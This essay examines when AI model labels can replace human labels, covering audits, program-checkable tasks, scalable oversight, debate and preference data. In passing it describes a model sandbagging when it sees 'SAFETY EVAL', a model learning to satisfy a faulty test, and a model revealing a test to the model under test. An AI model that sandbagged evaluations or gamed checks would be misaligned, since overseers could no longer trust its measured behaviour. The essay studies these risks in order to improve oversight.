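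*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a model judge's rates of false acceptance and false rejection in the calculation, whereas most evaluations treat the judge's verdicts as correct. A developer still needs some independent evidence about those rates.

### Settling the disputes

A small number of trustworthy labels can solve the audit problem more directly. Suppose people and the better model both label 1,000 examples. On average, both are right on 630, only the model is right on 270, only the people are right on 70, and neither is right on 30. Examples where they agree cannot show which labeller is better, so an expert needs to check only the 340 disagreements. If the expert judges 30 of these, chosen at random, without knowing who gave which label, the model should be right on about 24.

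Checking only the disputed examples misses the 30 that both labellers got wrong. A developer who wants to know how accurate the labels are, and not just which labeller is better, also has to check some of the examples on which the labellers agree.

The expert needs evidence that the original labellers didn't have. Another dentist who reads the same X-ray will probably miss the same disease, however many disputes between labellers they settle. A three-dimensional scan provides extra evidence, though it also misses about a tenth of cases. For other tasks, the extra evidence might be a laboratory test, a formal proof or a week spent studying the source documents.

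When no such evidence exists, developers can have a model help people settle disputes, but the benefit may not last. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed earlier experiments in which simple forms of assistance seemed to help people supervise models. It found that some of the success probably came from knowledge that the people had and the models lacked, and it warns that this advantage shrinks as models become more capable. People may also adopt the helper's answer, as several experiments have found, and the audit then measures agreement with the helper.

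### Tasks that a program can check

When a program can check an answer, as Lean can check a proof, the program should supply the label. People still have to make sure that the program tests the right thing, or a student model can learn to satisfy a faulty test.

Using a model judge for something that a program can calculate is also a mistake. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes tests of models on practical tasks such as converting files, and reserves model judges for criteria that a program cannot calculate. Even for these criteria, one judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items with its randomness setting at zero. In one test, the judging cost more than twice as much as the work it judged.

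Some questions that seem to need human judgement can be written as programs. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training a model to answer questions about another model's behaviour by predicting the results of experiments written in Python. For example, to find out whether a model deliberately does worse when it notices a test, a program gives it the same tasks with and without the words "SAFETY EVAL". Another model rates the skill of each answer from 0 to 10, and the program checks whether the average rating falls by more than 1.5 points.

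Steinhardt writes that such training data "can never be 'wrong'", because running the program gives the label. This is true of the program's output, but someone chose the threshold of 1.5, and if the rating model rates longer answers higher, the program may partly measure length. Under the proposal, a person can rerun the code and inspect the data, which is much easier than judging the original question from scratch, but they still have to decide whether the code measures the right thing.

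### Tasks that experts can check at a cost

The argument for model labels is most convincing where an expert can often establish the truth but cannot do so for every training example, as with medical answers, legal research and most scientific questions. If an audit shows that a model is more accurate, it should label most of the data, while experts settle disputes, check a random sample of the rest and write reference answers or rubrics.

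Models may replace less manual labelling than developers expect. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites research in which models replaced 9% to 33% of the manual labelling work on software engineering data, while people labelled the examples on which the model was less confident. Agreement between the raters did not change significantly. This stable agreement is reassuring if the original raters were good, but it can't show that the new labels were more accurate than the old ones.

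A model trained only on human labels may learn to ignore useful information. Alkhattab and Bokhary note that computer analysis can detect traces of disease in parts of an X-ray that dentists read as healthy. A model trained to match the dentists' readings learns to disregard those traces. Labels from the three-dimensional scans would teach it to use them.

If experts check nothing, nobody will notice when the labelling model is consistently wrong. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a paper on automatically grading students' answers, reviews earlier research on labelling by models and concludes that people need to validate the labels. It adds that human judgement has its own biases. *DALL* (2026) reports that people increasingly correct models' labels instead of writing their own, and warns that they may come to rely on the model too much.

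### Tasks that nobody can reliably check

The argument for model labels often begins with judgements that people cannot make, such as whether a very complicated research plan is sound. These are also the cases where it is hardest to show that a model's labels are better. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in AI safety research. It distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy for people, such as recognising a bus in a picture, but on others human judgement is systematically wrong.

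Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a safety assessment that combines the results of many experiments to estimate whether a new model is safe to use. Ten studies might each suggest that it is, but if all ten depend on the same mistaken assumption, they provide much less evidence than they appear to. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human approval does not show that such work is correct. Their argument supports the premise that people are weak supervisors, but they don't conclude that models should judge the work instead.

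They expect models' mistakes to be harder to catch than people's, partly because training on human feedback leaves the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss. Models may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, a model doing AI research might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model it is testing that this is a test. Models that share training data and parameters are also more likely to make the same mistakes.

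For these tasks, a developer shouldn't treat anyone's labels as ground truth. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward: training models on easier tasks in the hope that the models generalise to harder ones, and dividing a hard judgement into parts that people can assess. Neither is ready, because nobody can directly measure generalisation to a task they can't evaluate, and some of the parts will still be difficult to judge.

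A related proposal, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025), tries to make human mistakes less harmful. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of questions, though nobody knows which ones. Two models debate a claim, and the one arguing against it may overrule the human answers to that share of questions. With ideal debaters, the claim then succeeds only if some argument for it survives whichever answers the opponent rejects.

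A reader of the post, Wei Dai, asked how anyone could estimate $\varepsilon$ without ground truth. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes provide more accurate answers to compare with. Otherwise, developers could raise $\varepsilon$ until the debates stop producing useful results, then lower it slightly. He admitted that this sets $\varepsilon$ by what is competitive rather than what is safe. Another difficulty, according to *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, is that trained debaters might concentrate on unusual questions, where people are wrong much more often than they normally are.

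People are still needed to judge the parts they can and to decide how much to risk on the rest. Replacing them with a model would make the labels more consistent but would give no new reason to believe them. A developer who trained on those labels might get a system that is confidently wrong in ways that neither people nor other models detect.

### Tasks that depend on what people want

Some labels have no right answer apart from what people want, so people should supply them. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* gives examples such as which poem is better and which tone is kinder. A model's predictions may be good enough for minor decisions, but people must be able to overrule them. A model can completely miss a preference nobody has told it about, as happened with the poems about the sun.

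*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues against using models to label contested subjects such as hate speech. Models' labels tend to agree with one another more than people's do, and so can hide real disagreement. Suppose 60% of the people in a town find a joke offensive and 40% don't. Five copies of a model might all label it "offensive". The agreement would look excellent, but the developer would be training an assistant on labels that omit the view of 40% of the town.

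Paying people for labels doesn't guarantee that the labels express what those people think. *Crowdsourcing or AI Sourcing*, an opinion article in a computing magazine, points out that annotators may use a chatbot without telling the person who hired them. This might even improve the labels for factual questions, but it defeats the purpose of asking annotators for their own opinions.

Developers also have to decide whose wishes count and what to do when they conflict. A model can summarise the disagreement or help people understand the options, but if it makes the decision, its tendencies become the standard by which developers judge later models. If that decision is wrong, nobody could discover the mistake by comparing the labels with the standard.

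Some researchers hope to avoid labels. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) presents a talk by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He and David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, want AI systems to learn mainly from their own interactions with the world instead of from human data. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replies in *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that their plan does not explain how to make such a system's goals match what people want. The system can learn from experience what its actions lead to, but someone still has to choose which results to reward.
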